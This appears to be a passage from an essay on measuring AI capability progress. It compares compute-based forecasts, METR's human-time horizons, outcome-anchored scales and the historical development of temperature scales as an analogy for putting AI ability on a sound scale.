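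With the average slope, better methods added about 0.3 units a year at the frontier without any increase in compute. That is more than half of the overall trend of 0.55, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. Put another way, the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. So compute explains anywhere from a small part to most of the trend. The straight line also depends on methods improving at a steady rate, which the equation does not explain.

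Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also try to explain growth in the quality of methods. They assume that better methods come from experiments and that compute limits those experiments. The quality of methods then settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If a developer splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, and the time horizon is a power of compute multiplied by the quality of methods, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

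Their argument for the power law starts from the observation that horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, so the theory can't count as separate evidence for the straight trend. Their check within model families is closer to separate evidence because it doesn't use dates. For the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they plotted log horizon against log compute, converting benchmark scores into horizons for most of the points. Once each family and benchmark had its own starting level, one shared slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation. The points flattened somewhat at the top, though less so after an adjustment for inefficient use of compute. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

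Past trends can't settle the question, because compute and the calendar have advanced together. A slowdown in compute growth would separate them and allow an independent test. If compute growth, measured in logarithms, fell by half while better methods kept adding 0.3 units a year, the central estimates imply that the index's growth would slow from about 13 points a year to 10. If better methods also depend on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would slow to between 6 and 7. In both cases, ability plotted against date would bend. If the compute account is right, the bend should come when compute growth slows, allowing for the time needed to train and release a model, and its size should follow from a slope that researchers had already estimated within model families. A forecaster couldn't choose a convenient transform afterwards, because those within-family comparisons would already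 have fixed the scale.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated that if compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's spending projections imply, a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder slowdown, partly offset by more investment in better methods. Both forecasts could be wrong if AI models take over much of the research, which Whitfill and colleagues assume will not happen. The METR staff who studied Anthropic in October 2026 thought this had probably begun to speed up progress there, which counts against the assumption.

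### Human time as an outside anchor

Compute would base the ability scale's units on how developers make AI models, whereas METR bases them on the tasks. In the general method Nguyen and Fithian describe, researchers estimate how difficult each task is for AI models, work out how that difficulty depends on an outside quantity, and then express a model's ability as the amount of that quantity at which it succeeds half the time. METR uses the time humans take to complete a task, which has a true zero and real units, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task.

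Lewis doubts that those units carry over to ability, because human time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. In symbols,

human time = c × 10^(difficulty − skill)

where c is a constant. Someone who knows the multiplication tables answers in a second, while a child works the answer out much more slowly. A graduate-level problem might take a specialist an afternoon and an amateur weeks of study. If an AI model's ability rises steadily on the difficulty scale, its time horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential describes how human times stretch out. Lewis supports this with research on how long people take over test questions, where times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and skill acts as a multiplier.

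That research makes the logarithm a natural scale for human times, but it doesn't show that equal steps in log time are equal steps in difficulty. The statistical models in such research usually define a question's demands by the log time it takes, so the result comes partly from the definition. Lewis accepts that the choice between the two descriptions is largely a matter of interpretation. Minutes are the better unit for measuring how much paid work an AI model can do in one go, since a ten-hour task costs an employer ten times as much as a one-hour task. But METR cautions that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because failures on longer tasks may take people more work to fix.

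An anchor also has to predict which tasks AI models find hard. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks and found several places where a measure of length or value predicted little:

- **Video questions.** Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall to 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. Counting only the parts of a video needed for the answer didn't reveal a clear relation either.
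- **Freelance programming.** The price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours.
- **Hard science questions.** On GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict the results of the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

METR suggests that length predicts success poorly on the video benchmarks because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the AI models, doubling the length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. This rule is sensible for measuring horizons, which mean little unless success is related to time, but it excluded the benchmarks where human time clearly failed as an anchor. The exponential growth METR found across domains therefore can't show that human time works as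 a general anchor.

Human time predicted AI success much less well in a broader sample of work. Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers rate over 60,000 answers from 41 AI models to realistic text tasks from the workers' own occupations. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. From a starting rate of 60%, a drop of 0.27 is about 7 percentage points. The slope wasn't significantly different from zero in 11 of the 22 occupational groups. Small samples can't explain all of these results, because the group for doctors, nurses and other health professionals had over 5,000 ratings and a slope of just −0.06.

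With such flat slopes, the horizon is a poor measure of progress. Suppose an AI model improves its log-odds by 0.27 on tasks of every length, enough to raise a 60% success rate to 66%. This improvement multiplies its horizon by 1.8 on METR's slope, but by 10 on the slope from the occupational tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of only 2.7 months for their tasks, and they prefer to report success rates for this reason.

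Their study may understate the slope, because the raters estimated the times themselves, all the information for a task had to fit in a short prompt, and answers were limited to 700 words. These length limits exclude much of what makes long projects hard. But errors in the estimated times would explain the whole gap with METR's data only if the typical error were a factor of 5.5, which the researchers consider implausible. Human time is therefore a reasonable anchor for METR's kind of software task, except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and a poor one for the written work in their survey.

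### Anchoring to outcomes

Economists who study children have tried to anchor ability to its consequences. *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) estimates how much early and late investments in children add to their skills. Because test scores have arbitrary units, the paper expresses skills in terms of adult outcomes, such as years of schooling completed. Bond and Lang's education-based scale for the test-score gap between Black and white children works on the same principle.

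Measuring each score by the average outcome of the people who have it removes the original scale completely. If a researcher transforms every score with a strictly increasing function, the same people still share a score, so their average outcome does not change. Suppose people with scores of 1, 2 and 3 average 11, 12 and 15 years of schooling. Measured in schooling, the second step is three times as large as the first, and it stays three times as large if the scores become 1, 4 and 9.

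Anchoring scores to an outcome still requires choosing the outcome, and even earnings and log earnings would space the scores differently. The scale also changes whenever the relation between score and outcome changes. If employers start to pay more for the same skills, the anchored value of a score rises even though nobody's skills have improved.

For AI models, the outcome could be the share of real jobs that clients accept, the hours of work saved or the money users pay. Results would arrive within months instead of decades, but the relation between scores and outcomes would be less stable. A 2024 model would probably save more time in a firm that has since reorganised its work around AI than it did at release. Revenue also depends on prices and competition. Safety thresholds pose a more basic problem because the relevant outcome is severe harm. Researchers can't calibrate a scale against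 events that everyone is trying to prevent, and they can't observe outcomes for abilities that no model has yet. Anchoring to ordinary outcomes is therefore better suited to describing past gains than to extending a trend towards dangerous capabilities.

### What made temperature a real scale

Physicists once faced the same circular problem in measuring temperature, and eventually solved it. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how instrument makers marked thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between the marks into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at those two points but not between them. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, physicists needed a thermometer they already knew to be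 right.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave readings several degrees apart. Air thermometers agreed even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. This gave physicists a reason to prefer air thermometers without relying on any theory of heat, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly.

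The AI counterpart of a thermometer is a set of tasks and a rule for turning results into a number. Two such instruments are of the same type if researchers build them to the same specification. To repeat Regnault's test on METR's method, two teams would write separate sets of tasks to the same specification, time separate groups of people, and test the same AI models. Two of those models would serve as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water, and both instruments should then give every other model the same value, within sampling error, over the whole range. A high correlation wouldn't be enough, since the mercury and water thermometers were highly correlated too. Epoch could run the same test on its index by splitting its benchmarks into two non-overlapping sets.

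Nobody has yet run METR's version of the test properly. METR's old and new task sets gave similar horizons for the same AI models, but Zhao counts 155 tasks in both sets, out of 170 in the old and 228 in the new. The people METR timed correspond to the glass. METR notes that averaging their times differently would lengthen the task times by about 25%, and that top engineers would be faster than the people it recruited. If these differences multiply every task's time by the same factor, the two fixed points would correct for them. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, which is a more serious problem. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the scale is stretched or squeezed at the top, and METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

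Regnault's test could rule instruments out, but it couldn't say what a degree was. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, answered that with a theory. In the version of 1854, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

The definition does not refer to any liquid or gas. Thomson and James Joule then measured how real gases depart from ideal behaviour, so physicists could calculate an air thermometer's error and correct for it.

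The AI counterpart would be a law that relates ability to something measurable without benchmarks and holds for every kind of AI model. The obvious candidate is compute, adjusted for the quality of training methods. Two models would be one step apart if, with methods held fixed, getting from one to the other took ten times the compute. The law would have to give steps of the same size in every model family and predict how each benchmark's success curve departs from the ideal one. Current estimates don't meet the first condition: ten times the compute raises ability by 0.28 units in one Llama family and 0.46 in another. With only four models in each family, however, the difference may be noise.

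Even a successful theory can leave the choice of scale open. In 1848, Thomson had proposed a different scale, on which a perfect engine would get the same work from a unit of heat falling through any one degree. In modern terms, that scale is the logarithm of the 1854 one, so a temperature that rises in a straight line on the 1848 scale rises exponentially on the 1854 scale. Physicists kept the 1854 scale partly because it agreed closely with the air thermometers they already trusted. A law of AI ability could leave the same choice between a quantity and its logarithm, and so between calling progress steady and calling it exponential.
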